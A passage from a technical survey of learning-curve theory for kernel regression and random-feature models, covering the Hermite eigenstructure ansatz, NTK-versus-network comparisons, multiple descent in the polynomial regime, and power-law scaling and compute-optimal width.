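| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.200 | −0.113 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

Pretraining lowers g in every pair and raises h by more. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set reduces the error by about 4% with random features and 11% with pretrained ones. On Fashion-MNIST, whose greyscale images of clothes look little like ImageNet photographs, pretraining improves the rate only slightly. All the values of h are negative, so the squared weights grow with i, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that b has no finite length.

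### Learning curves from the covariance of the images

GCV requires a new kernel matrix for every kernel and sample size. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), including James Simon of the eigenlearning work, tried to predict whole learning curves without a kernel matrix. They studied kernels that depend only on the lengths and inner products of the inputs, as the NTK of any fully connected network does, and proposed an approximate formula for their eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, called the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz.

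The formula starts from the principal components of the inputs, the coordinates along the eigenvectors of their covariance, each rescaled to variance one. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these components. The eigenvalue of each product is

(a constant for its total degree) × (the variance of each component, raised to the power of its degree)

The constants come from the Taylor series of the kernel on a sphere with the typical length of the inputs. For a Gaussian kernel of width 2, each extra degree divides the constant by 4. If the first component z₁ has variance 0.4, the linear function z₁ has an eigenvalue of 0.1 and the quadratic (z₁² − 1)/√2 has an eigenvalue of 0.01, both relative to the constant function. On the same scale, a linear function of a component with variance 0.02 has an eigenvalue of 0.005. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic function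 of the high-variance component before the linear function of the low-variance one. With isotropic inputs, the order of learning would depend only on degree.

Hermite polynomials appear because a wide Gaussian kernel amounts to a list of features 1, x, x², x³, ..., each much smaller than the one before. The largest direction of variation is nearly the constant function, and the next is x. The third is what remains of x² after removing its overlap with the constant. For Gaussian x, this remainder is proportional to x² − 1. Karkada and colleagues proved that the formula becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits of this kind, but for real data it is a guess that has to be tested.

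They also needed the target's component along each eigenfunction. They evaluated 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 labelled images and measured how strongly the labels correlated with each. The polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so measuring the correlations directly would count some of the signal twice. To avoid this, they removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees. They then used the population error formula to calculate the learning curve. The "raw data statistics" of the title therefore include a large labelled sample, though the same measurements can be reused for any kernel of this type.

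The tests used SVHN, ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million artificial images that imitate CIFAR-10. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals and odd house numbers from even ones. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely for Gaussian and Laplace kernels. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the formula also predicted how many examples the kernel needs to bring the error below 0.5, including constant factors. When Karkada and colleagues instead computed the eigenvalues numerically from 25,000 images, the predictions got worse as the training set approached that size. Treating the images as isotropic Gaussian data gave badly wrong curves.

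### Where the Hermite formula fails

The formula fails when the kernel is too narrow, because the higher-degree features are then no longer small. It can also fail when the inputs have few effective dimensions, measured by (sum of λ_i)² / (sum of λ_i²). It still works for the Gaussian kernel in this case. The Laplace kernel and the ReLU's NTK are not smooth where two inputs coincide, so the formula works for them only when the inputs have nearly equal length. About 20 effective dimensions were usually enough for the Laplace kernel.

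Untreated CIFAR-5m has only about nine. For the less smooth kernels, Karkada and colleagues therefore made the image variances more equal and rescaled each image to length one. Without the rescaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels were wrong. Their main learning curves for the NTK used synthetic targets as well as treated inputs, so the test is weaker for the NTK, the kernel that matters most here.

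Finally, the data must be close enough to Gaussian. The formula worked best on photographs, followed by house numbers, then MNIST digits, then a table of mushroom characteristics. The leading principal components of photographs have nearly bell-shaped distributions, while those of the mushroom data do not. Nobody has yet found a measurable condition for how close to Gaussian the data must be.

### Frozen kernels and trained networks

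These results don't show that a frozen kernel predicts how a network trained in the ordinary way will perform. Adlam and Pennington's simulations had already found a gap between the two on synthetic data. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, which both co-wrote, compared kernels and networks on CIFAR-10, using small learning rates and squared loss, where they should agree best.

The theory did well for fully connected networks. A single network with three layers of width 2,048 had a mean squared error of about 0.044, compared with 0.031 for its infinite-width NTK. Averaging 64 networks with different initial weights reduced the error to 0.030. The single network was worse than the NTK mainly because of the variance from its initial weights, as the variance calculations would suggest.

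Convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image before the output layer, by contrast, had lower error than the kernel. The error was about 0.021 for a single network and about 0.017 for an average of 64 networks, compared with 0.023 for the kernel. Variance cannot explain this gap, because averaging the networks reduces variance and widens the gap.

Ordinary training methods also break the match between a network and its kernel. Learning rates above a critical value drive the weights away from the region where the linear approximation holds. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the NTK pulls them towards their initial values. In convolutional networks without the averaging step, weight decay combined with early stopping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, making the networks more accurate than their kernels. The study also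 found that the kernel for training only the output layer usually outperformed the full NTK when each had a well-chosen ridge penalty.

A comparison at one sample size can mislead, because the ranking may change with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the rates at which the errors fall. They trained a convolutional network, its empirical NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, using the same optimiser for all three. If the share of errors falls like m to a negative power, the exponents imply:

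| model | exponent | extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network remained ahead when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate by moderate factors, removed momentum or trained to convergence. The exponent was 0.276 for a network a quarter as wide and 0.279 for one sixteen times as wide.

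They also varied the width at a fixed sample size. As the width grew, the empirical NTK's performance improved steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel, as the formulas for frozen features predict. On these tasks, the trained network classified better at first, but its performance then declined towards that of the same kernel.

These results cover a few architectures and two binary image-classification tasks, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that they hold in every case. Larger comparisons are hard to run. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) notes that memory grows with the square of the sample size and computing time with its cube, which had confined most work on infinite-width kernels to small data sets.

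### How the features change during training

Vyas and colleagues also used the trained network's empirical NTK for kernel regression. This kernel kept improving as they trained the network on more data. But when they fixed the number of examples used to train the network and gave more data only to the regression, its error again fell more slowly than the network's. The kernel also improved throughout most of a training run, whereas earlier studies had suggested that it changes quickly at the start and then settles.

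This explains how a frozen kernel can come close to fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' experiments yet fall behind a network trained from scratch. Their pretrained kernels already contained what the network had learned from ImageNet, and the random-matrix formulas give the error for a fixed kernel. Measuring g and h before and after pretraining shows what changed, but the theory does not derive that change from the training process.

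Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with two wide hidden layers, scaled so that the features change during training. They trained the networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time, with fresh examples at every step. On Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m, the eigenvalues from their formula predicted the order in which the networks learned the polynomials. With a frozen kernel, training time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, but in these networks it was inversely proportional to the eigenvalue's square root. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times. The square-root rule held when they changed the width, batch size and learning rate, but it is an empirical finding that they did not derive.

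## 2022: more samples than input dimensions

When the number of examples m is proportional to the input dimension n0 and the inputs are isotropic, kernels and random feature models learn only the linear part of their target. Practitioners usually have much more data than that. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, or about 77 examples per dimension, and kernel regression learns nonlinear functions from it. In 2022, two papers studied the case where m grows like n0^k for any whole number k. They proved that, with isotropic data, a kernel learns its target one polynomial degree at a time, and that its error can peak at each degree.

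### One level of eigenvalues per degree

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √n0. Take a kernel that depends only on rho = x·x′/n0, with the constant term removed:

K(x, x′) = c1² rho + c2² rho² + c3² rho³ + …

For an infinitely wide random feature model, the c_k are the Hermite coefficients of the activation function. No direction on the sphere is special, so all degree-k polynomials that are orthogonal to all lower-degree polynomials share one eigenvalue. There are N_k ≈ n0^k/k! independent polynomials of this kind. Their eigenvalues add up to about c_k², so each is about c_k²/N_k.

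With n0 = 100, there are 100 linear functions, 5,049 quadratic ones and 171,600 cubic ones. For the ReLU, each linear function has an eigenvalue of 0.0025 and each quadratic one 0.000016, about 160 times smaller. The ReLU's c3 is zero, so without biases this kernel never learns a cubic function. The kernel creates the gaps in the spectrum, which resembles that of data with a few separate scales even though the data here have only one.

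### Learned, partly learned and unlearned degrees

Let m be comparable to N_k. The equation for the effective ridge kappa then reads

m ≈ N_1 + … + N_(k−1) + N_k λ_k/(λ_k + kappa) + (gamma + c_(k+1)² + c_(k+2)² + …)/kappa

where λ_k = c_k²/N_k. Its solution kappa is of order 1/m.

Functions of degree below k have eigenvalues far above kappa, so the model learns them completely. Learning them takes only a small share of the m examples, because N_(k−1) is smaller than N_k by a factor of about n0/k.

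Functions of degree above k have eigenvalues far below kappa, so the model learns none of them. They still affect the fit, as the nonlinear part did in the proportional limit. Because they far outnumber the examples, their part of the kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and adds to the ridge. The part of the target with degree above k acts as label noise.

That leaves degree k, which the model learns partly. Let R be the total ridge relative to the kernel's weight on this degree, (gamma + c_(k+1)² + …)/c_k². The fraction u of each degree-k coefficient that the average fit misses solves

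(1 − u)(1 + R/u) = m/N_k

This is the equation for the infinitely wide random feature model in the proportional limit, with N_k in place of n0. Write F_k for the variance of the target's degree-k part and F_> for that of all higher degrees. The error against the noise-free target is

(u² F_k + F_> + s f)/(1 − f), where f = (N_k/m)(1 − u)²

So each degree in turn presents the model with a new linear regression problem, in which the "inputs" are the N_k polynomials.

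The following values are for the infinitely wide ReLU model with n0 = 100 and no ridge penalty. The target has variance one, half linear and half quadratic. The equation for kappa keeps both levels.

| m | linear part learned | quadratic part learned | error without label noise | contribution of label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.27 s |
| 100 | 55% | 0.8% | 0.86 | 0.45 s |
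| 500 | 92% | 7% | 0.56 | 0.28 s |
| 1,000 | 97% | 15% | 0.46 | 0.27 s |
| 2,500 | 99% | 39% | 0.29 | 0.52 s |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 68% | 0.10 | 0.93 s |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 88% | 0.011 | 0.68 s |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.11 s |

The label-noise column has two peaks, one between 100 and 200 examples and one between 5,000 and 6,000, while the noise-free error has none. In the limit of large n0, the noise-free error would be a staircase with a flat step at 0.5 between the two levels, but at n0 = 100 the steps merge.

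### When a level produces a peak

At m = N_k, the equation for u becomes u² = R(1 − u). If R is small, u is about √R, and the factor f/(1 − f) that multiplies both the label noise and F_> is about 1/(2√R). A tall peak therefore requires a kernel with much less weight above degree k than on degree k, and either label noise or a target with a substantial higher-degree part.

Xiao, Hu, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, proved the error formula for inputs on a sphere. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, proved it both for the sphere and for inputs whose coordinates are all ±1. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier established the flat steps of the staircase, where m lies well between two levels. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan's formulas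 had already predicted what happens at the levels themselves, but only by assuming that independent Gaussian features can replace the kernel's features.

The main difficulty was that these features, like those of a hidden layer, are far from jointly independent. Both papers proved that the eigenvalues of the degree-k feature matrix still follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Each polynomial depends, at least approximately, on only a few input coordinates, so most pairs of features are nearly independent. The right covariance alone does not guarantee the law. Misiakiewicz gives a counterexample that amounts to setting all the features of a random half of the inputs to zero and multiplying those of the other inputs by √2. The eigenvalues then no longer follow the law, although the covariance is unchanged.

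Misiakiewicz also describes the form of a model that fits noisy labels exactly in this setting. It is the sum of a smooth polynomial of degree k, which makes the predictions, and narrow spikes at the training points, which correct the polynomial's errors there. A new input almost never lands on a spike, so the spikes add almost nothing to the test error.

Xiao and colleagues tested the formula with n0 = 24 and up to 24,000 examples. Their kernel's weight fell by a factor of 32 from each degree to the next, the labels had no noise, and the target contained every degree up to seven. The numbers of functions up to degrees one, two, three and four are 24, 323, 2,899 and 20,149, so 24,000 examples were enough to reach four peaks. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curve, including its peaks, even though 24 is not a large dimension.

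They then varied the factor between degrees in a convolutional kernel. The error had several peaks with factors of 32 and 128, and fell steadily with factors of 2 and 8. The formula for the first level gives amplification factors of about 2.3 and 5.2 for 32 and 128, and 0.17 and 0.89 for 2 and 8. The ReLU's quadratic level has an amplification factor of about 0.90, close to the value for 8. So an ordinary activation function may show no peak when the labels are clean, even on perfectly isotropic data.

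The convolutional kernel's architecture reduces the number of functions to learn, because it cuts the input into separate patches and adds up functions of one patch at a time. Six patches of 20 dimensions give 1,254 quadratic functions, compared with 7,259 on a sphere in all 120 dimensions. Learning a target of this form therefore takes about a sixth of the data.

Both proofs treat the target's coefficients of degree k and higher as random. Xiao and colleagues found that the formula also worked for individual draws of the target. According to Misiakiewicz, a proof for a fixed target with k of two or more would need a local law for the polynomial features, which nobody had at the time.

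### How wide the network has to be

These results describe infinitely wide networks. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, let the width n1 grow as a power of n0 as well. They summarise the outcome in a rule of thumb:

error with m examples and n1 units ≈ the larger of (error with m examples and unlimited width) and (error with n1 units and unlimited data)

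With n0 = 100, a network with 1,000 hidden units and a million examples learns roughly the linear part of its target, because 1,000 lies between 100 and 5,049. A network with a million hidden units and 1,000 examples does the same. The rule doesn't account for the peak at n1 = m, which remains at every scale and diverges as the ridge goes to zero.

When m and n1 are both comparable to N_k, Hu and colleagues found that the error has the same form as in the proportional limit. One can therefore carry over the earlier result for the excess error of a finite network. Without a ridge penalty and above the threshold, it is

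(u F_k + F_> + s)/(n1/m − 1)

With ten hidden units per example, the excess error is a ninth of the missed variance and noise combined, and with a hundred it is about a hundredth. Widening the network therefore stops helping once n1 is a large multiple of m, even if n1 grows as a higher power of n0. In simulations with n0 = 100, m = 12,500 and a target with quadratic and cubic parts, the error peaked at n1 = m and then fell to its infinite-width value, as predicted.

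In 2017, Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco proved that a much smaller width, roughly √m random features, can be enough to match kernel regression. They kept the input dimension fixed, assumed that the kernel can represent the target with finite norm, and compared how fast the errors decrease, up to a constant factor, whereas Hu and colleagues calculated the error itself, for targets that may have parts the kernel cannot yet learn.

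Width can also hurt if the ridge is too small. In the ReLU example at m = 5,000, the infinitely wide model has an error of 0.10 + 0.93 s. A network too narrow to represent quadratic functions, with n1 far below m, would in the limit have an error of 0.5, with almost nothing added by noise, so it does better once s exceeds about 0.43. In Hu and colleagues' examples, the error falls steadily as either m or n1 grows if the best ridge is used at each point.

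They also proved that, for squared loss with a ridge penalty, replacing the polynomial features with Gaussian ones still leaves the limiting error unchanged. Beyond the proportional limit, this equivalence generally fails for other losses.

### Finite sizes and the valleys between levels

Each limiting formula covers one level, but an actual learning curve passes through several. Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, used the replica method to derive one set of equations for the whole curve. They replaced the random feature model with a noisy polynomial model that keeps every degree up to a chosen cut-off. They tested it on a classification task with n0 = 30, n1 = 10,000 and labels given by the sign of a polynomial with equal linear and quadratic parts. As m increased from about 10 to 100,000, the simulated error stepped down near m = 30 and again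 near m = 450, then peaked near m = 10,000, where m equals the width. A single theoretical curve with a cut-off at degree three matched the simulations well throughout. When they varied the width instead, no single cut-off fitted the whole curve, and the appropriate cut-off rose with n1.

Between two levels, label noise adds roughly s(N_k/m + m/N_(k+1)) to the error of a ridgeless fit, up to constants. The first term is the usual error from fitting N_k coefficients to noisy labels. The second comes from the next level, which the model has barely started to learn. The sum is smallest about midway between the levels on a logarithmic scale, where it is of order s/√n0. This is why the valley in the table is so shallow for n0 = 100, falling only to about 0.27 s.

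Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, worked out how weakening the ridge affects the error when m grows like any fixed power of n0. Their targets have less and less variance at higher degrees, so the error can shrink to zero as the dimension grows. For relatively rough targets, the error still shrinks at the best possible rate if the ridge is reduced from its best value, even all the way to an exact fit. For smoother targets, a range of ridge values before the exact fit gives an error larger by a power of n0. The boundary between the two cases depends on how fast m grows with n0.

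### Inputs with unequal variances

When inputs lie on a sphere, all functions of the same degree are equally hard to learn, which is not true of real data. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) instead studies polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs whose variance along the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−alpha). The eigenvalue of a product of several input directions is then roughly proportional to the product of their variances, as in the Hermite formula of Karkada and colleagues. The eigenvalues within each degree therefore spread out, so the square of the highest-variance direction can have a much larger eigenvalue than a typical quadratic function.

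For alpha below 1, the noise peaks stay at m of order n0^k but shrink as alpha grows. If the target lies mostly along the strongest directions, the model learns its degree-k part before the corresponding peak, once m is of order n0^(k(1 − alpha)). With n0 = 10,000 and alpha = 1/2, the quadratic part needs on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100 million. The other quadratic functions still produce a peak near 100 million examples, but they matter little to such a target.

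This speed-up depends on how well the target aligns with the strongest directions of the input. Rizzi and colleagues also considered targets that depend on the input through a single direction. The model learns such a target early if that direction is the strongest one, but if the direction is random, the model still needs on the order of n0^k examples for degree k, as on the sphere. Both results assume that Hermite polynomials can stand in for the true eigenfunctions. There is numerical evidence for this assumption but no proof.

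When alpha is above 1, a few directions hold most of the variance no matter how large n0 is, and the peaks disappear. A ridgeless fit then absorbs noise equal to the same multiple of s at every sample size, while with a fixed positive ridge the absorbed noise shrinks as m grows.

Realistic spectra look more like this last case. Karkada and colleagues' artificial photographs have few effective dimensions, and the eigenvalues of Wei and colleagues' ResNet kernels fall roughly like i^(−1−g), with no wide gaps. For an exact power law of this form, f stays at g/(1 + g) and a ridgeless fit absorbs noise of g s at every m, with no peaks. Real data can still produce a peak, as Canatar and colleagues found when they added label noise to handwritten digits. But the regular series of peaks, one for each polynomial degree, has so far appeared only with synthetic inputs that are isotropic or nearly so.

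## From 2022: power laws in data, width and training time

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the test loss of a large language model falls as a power law in the size of the model and of its training set. Multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor, as long as the model is large enough to use the data. Otherwise, the loss levels off. The same holds with data and model size swapped. Researchers call these relationships neural scaling laws, and AI companies use them to decide how to spend a computing budget. Atanasov and colleagues put the exponents for language models below 0.1, which means that halving the loss takes more than a thousand times as much data.

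The random-matrix formulas also produce power laws if the eigenvalues of the data and the components of the target fall as powers. In these models one can calculate the exponents.

### Where the exponent comes from

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue of the input covariance, or of the kernel, is i^(−a) with a above 1, and the i-th direction contributes i^(−1−t) to the variance of the target. The variance from directions beyond the first k then falls as k^(−t). A large t means the target depends mostly on the leading directions.

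Without a ridge penalty, the effective ridge kappa is the value at which the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + kappa) equals m. That sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above kappa, and there are about kappa^(−1/a) of those. Setting this equal to m gives

kappa ∝ m^(−a)

The model learns roughly the first m directions and misses the tail of the target, which contributes an error of order m^(−t). It also misses a small fraction of each leading direction, of order kappa, which adds an error of order kappa², or m^(−2a). The variance factor 1/(1 − f) approaches the constant a, so it does not affect the exponent. The exponent of the error is therefore the smaller of t and 2a.

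For a = 2 and t = 1, the error is about 2.47/m, so ten times the data reduces it to a tenth. With t = 0.1, the same increase would reduce the error by only 21%.

Label noise changes the exponent. A ridgeless fit absorbs noise of (a − 1)s at every sample size, and the error cannot fall below that. A ridge penalty helps by reducing the number of directions that the model learns. If it learns L of them, the noise contributes about sL/m and the missed part of the target about L^(−t). The two balance when L is of order m^(1/(t + 1)), and the error then falls as m^(−t/(t + 1)), provided t is at most 2a. For a = 2 and t = 1, the formulas give:

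| m | no noise, no ridge | s = 0.01, no ridge | s = 0.01, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.010 | 0.00016 |

So the same data and target give an exponent of 1, an exponent near 1/2, or a plateau, depending on the noise and the ridge.

### Power laws in images and text

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether real data have such eigenvalues by computing the sample covariance of CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 numbers each) and of Wikipedia text, with each token represented by the 768 numbers that the language model GPT-2 assigns to it. In both cases the eigenvalues followed a power law from about the tenth onwards. Adding samples extended the power law to more eigenvalues, but only up to the number of input coordinates.

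This is a problem for linear models. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but a linear model has only 3,072 directions to use. When Maloney and colleagues passed 15,000 of the images through a random linear map to a larger space, they added only zero eigenvalues. But when they applied a ReLU after the map, the power law continued past 3,072 and extended further as they added features. The new directions are nonlinear functions of the pixels. The exponent decreased slightly, which by itself makes learning slower.

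Their solvable model leaves out the nonlinearity and starts from a long power law instead. Each input is a Gaussian vector in a "latent" space with far more dimensions than there are examples or features, and its variances fall as i^(−a). The model sees n1 random linear combinations of these coordinates. The target is a linear function with no preferred direction, which corresponds to t = a − 1. As Atanasov and colleagues restate the result, the error without a ridge is proportional to

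n1^(1−a) / (1 − n1/m) if n1 is below m

m^(1−a) / (1 − m/n1) if m is below n1

The error follows a power law in whichever is scarcer, features or examples, and increasing the other brings the error towards a plateau. With a = 1.5, quadrupling the scarcer resource halves the error. Both expressions diverge at n1 = m, but regularisation removes this peak, and it is then best to increase features and examples in equal proportion.

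The power law breaks down once m or n1 exceeds the latent dimension. At the time, nobody had seen such a breakdown in language models, and Maloney and colleagues did not know how large the latent dimension of real text or images was.

### The S-transform as a multiplier of the ridge

Atanasov and colleagues derived this result and many earlier ones from the S-transform, which gives the factor by which a finite training set or a random feature map raises the ridge. The S-transform of a product of unrelated matrices is the product of their S-transforms, so multiplying the factors gives the total increase.

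Let L again be the number of learned directions, the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + kappa). A finite training set contributes the factor 1/(1 − L/m), and n1 Gaussian features contribute 1/(1 − L/n1), so

kappa = (gamma/m) / [(1 − L/m)(1 − L/n1)]

With 1,000 examples, 2,000 features and 500 learned directions, the training set doubles the ridge and the features raise the result by a third. As gamma goes to zero, kappa can stay positive only if one of the brackets also goes to zero. L must then equal the smaller of m and n1, which is why the error is determined by whichever is scarcer, examples or features.

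For other kinds of features, only the factor changes. If the model uses n1 random orthogonal directions out of n0, the factor is (1 − L/n0)/(1 − L/n1). This is closer to 1 than the factor for Gaussian features, because a Gaussian map distorts the inputs as well as discarding directions.

Generalised cross-validation uses the training set's factor but not the features' factor, because the model uses the same features for training and testing. In the example, the test error is therefore four times the training error.

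The rule requires the matrices to be "free", which roughly means that their eigenvectors are randomly rotated relative to each other. Training correlates each layer's weights with the data and with the weights of other layers, so the rule does not extend easily to trained networks.

### When width matters long before the threshold

Atanasov and colleagues worked out when variance from the random features limits a model that has many more features than examples. Without noise or a ridge, the excess error due to finite width is c/(n1/m − 1), as before, where c is the missed part of the target, the sum of λ_i β_i² kappa/(λ_i + kappa). The error at infinite width contains the same sum with kappa/(λ_i + kappa) squared. If t is below a, both sums fall as m^(−t). If t is above a, c falls only as m^(−a) while the error at infinite width falls faster, so the error due to finite width becomes the larger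 part as m grows.

For a = 2 and t = 3, the error at infinite width is about 6.1/m³, and finite width adds about 4.1/(m n1) as long as m is well below n1. With a million features, the two terms are equal at around 1,200 examples. At 10,000 examples, the model still has a hundred features per example, but its error is nearly 70 times that of an infinitely wide model. The learning curve falls as 1/m³ at first and then as 1/m.

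The condition that t exceeds a holds when the target's weight vector has finite length, which means the kernel can represent the target exactly. Models with random features lose part of this advantage, but averaging many of them restores it.

### Error bounds that do not involve the input dimension

Most of these formulas come from limits in which the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions grow in a fixed relation. A practitioner with one data set cannot tell which limit applies. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, analysed ridge regression without assuming a fixed ratio. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, then did the same for random features and proved a formula that James Simon and others had conjectured.

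They bounded the gap between the formula and the actual test error for given values of m, n1 and the ridge. In typical cases the gap is at most of order 1/√m + 1/√n1 times the predicted error, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the input dimension, and the number of underlying features can be infinite. Scaling the bound with the error matters when the error shrinks as a power of m, because a fixed margin would eventually be larger than the error.

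The proof requires a positive ridge and assumes that certain sums over the features stay close to their averages. Many nonlinear models violate this assumption, including some standard ones with inputs on a sphere, though Defilippis and colleagues expect a weaker one to suffice. Their predictions agreed closely with simulations on 300 images from Fashion-MNIST over a range of widths and ridges.

For power-law eigenvalues and targets, their formula gives the error as a sum of three terms. Leaving out constant factors, and with them the peak at n1 = m, one can write it as

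error ≈ L^(−min(t, 2a)) + L^(1 − min(t, a))/n1 + s L/m

where L is the smallest of m, n1 and (gamma/m)^(−1/a). The terms are the error at infinite width, the error due to the random features and the absorbed noise. Defilippis and colleagues let the width and the ridge vary as powers of m and mapped out which term dominates. These are the phases of the error rate. If neither the ridge nor the width limits L, for example, then L = m and noisy labels keep the error constant.

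The formula also shows how many features are enough for the best rate. With a = 2, t = 3 and a million noisy examples, the best L is of order m^(1/4), or about 32. The middle term is no larger than the others once n1 reaches about √m, or 1,000 features. Rudi and Rosasco's upper bound would give m^(5/8), or about 5,600. All these figures ignore constant factors. For targets with t below a, the width only has to match L.

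The number of features therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of examples, although it does in Maloney and colleagues' model. Their model has no label noise and its target has no preferred direction, so each additional example gives information about a new direction, which takes another feature to represent. Label noise limits the number of directions worth learning.

### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

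So far the fit has been the exact solution of the regression problem, but large models train for a limited time and often use each example only once. In 2022, Courtney Paquette, Elliot Paquette, Adlam and Pennington derived exact equations for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on high-dimensional least-squares problems. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied equations of this kind to random features with power-law data. In its setup, each SGD step uses a new example and the labels have no noise.

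A step does two things. It shrinks the error along each eigenvector by a factor of about 1 − rλ_i, where r is the learning rate and λ_i is now an eigenvalue of the features' covariance. And because a single example gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, it adds random error, in proportion to the current loss. The expected loss after N steps is therefore

loss(N) = G(N) + A(N − 1) loss(0) + A(N − 2) loss(1) + … + A(0) loss(N − 1)

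Here G(N) is the loss that gradient descent would reach with exact gradients, and A(j) is the share of the random error that remains j steps after it entered. For small learning rates,

A(j) ≈ r² × the sum of λ_i² (1 − rλ_i)^(2j)

Summing this over all j gives about r/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues. If the total is 1 or more, the random error compounds and the loss grows without limit. A fixed learning rate works when a is above 1, because the eigenvalues have a finite sum, but when a is below 1 the sum grows with the dimension, so the learning rate has to shrink.

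Paquette and colleagues replaced the resolvent in G and A with its deterministic equivalent. They did not prove that the replacement is accurate enough, but the resulting curves matched SGD runs with 200 to 12,800 features.

### How large a model to train

For a above 1, the loss is of the same order as the sum of four terms:

- N^(−t/a), from directions that training has not yet reached
- n1^(−min(t, a)), from the part of the target that n1 features cannot represent
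- N^(−(1 − 1/a))/n1, from distortion by the random features (only if t exceeds a)
- N^(−(2 − 1/a)), from the randomness of SGD

N steps of training are enough to learn the directions with eigenvalues above roughly 1/N, and there are about L = N^(1/a) of these. With this L, the distortion term is the same as the error due to random features in the ridge formula, because early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty.

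Each step takes an amount of computation proportional to n1, so the total is C = N n1. A wider model leaves fewer steps. In one example with a budget of 10⁷ operations, a model with 1,600 parameters was too small and one with 51,200 had too little time to train. The best had about 6,400. To find the best width in general, one sets the two largest competing terms equal. For a = 2 this gives:

| t | terms that balance | best width | loss | effect of 100 times more computation |
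|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unreached directions and limited width | C^(1/3) | C^(−1/3) | width × 4.6, loss ÷ 4.6 |
| 2.5 | unreached directions and distortion | C^(3/7) | C^(−5/7) | width × 7.2, loss ÷ 27 |
| 4 | SGD noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(−3/4) | width × 10, loss ÷ 32 |

These are three of the phases in the paper's title. The others occur when a is below 1. In every phase, continuing to train through the stage where distortion dominates wastes computation, because a larger model would reduce the loss with less computation. Where SGD noise matters, a different training algorithm could change the best width.

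The exponent 1/2 in the last row matches a rule for training language models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each as the square root of computation, and then trained a language model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's earlier exponents had favoured growing the model faster than the data. Paquette and colleagues found that the best width grows as C^(1/2) in three of their phases, whatever the values of a and t within them, and they present this as a theoretical confirmation of the Chinchilla rule. Their result shows that the rule can hold for many data sets. But the balance between terms differs among the three phases, and other phases have other exponents, so the agreement does not show which phase, if any, describes a language model.

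Measured exponents can also mislead, because a line that looks straight over a few orders of magnitude may still be bending. Paquette and colleagues applied Hoffmann's fitting methods to their own model. Near a boundary between phases, the fitted exponent of the loss was 0.648, against a predicted 0.643, and two estimates of the exponent for the best width were 0.508 and 0.525, against 0.5. Elsewhere the match was worse, and in some cases the exponents were still drifting at the largest sizes that a day of computing on one high-end GPU could reach.

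### Training repeatedly on the same data

When a model sees the same examples many times, the random errors of successive steps are no longer independent. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) used methods from statistical physics to analyse this case for power-law kernels. They model training as continuous-time gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. This becomes ordinary gradient descent when the noise is removed, and the noisy version converges to the Bayesian posterior of a Gaussian process as training time goes to infinity.

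The eigenvectors of the true covariance do not evolve independently, because a finite sample mixes them. Kramp and colleagues showed that in high dimensions one can treat them as separate if each equation includes a memory of its own past. Let v_i be the part of the target's weight along direction i that the model has not yet learned. On average, v_i follows

dv_i/dt = gamma (β_i − v_i) − m λ_i × (a weighted sum of past values of v_i)

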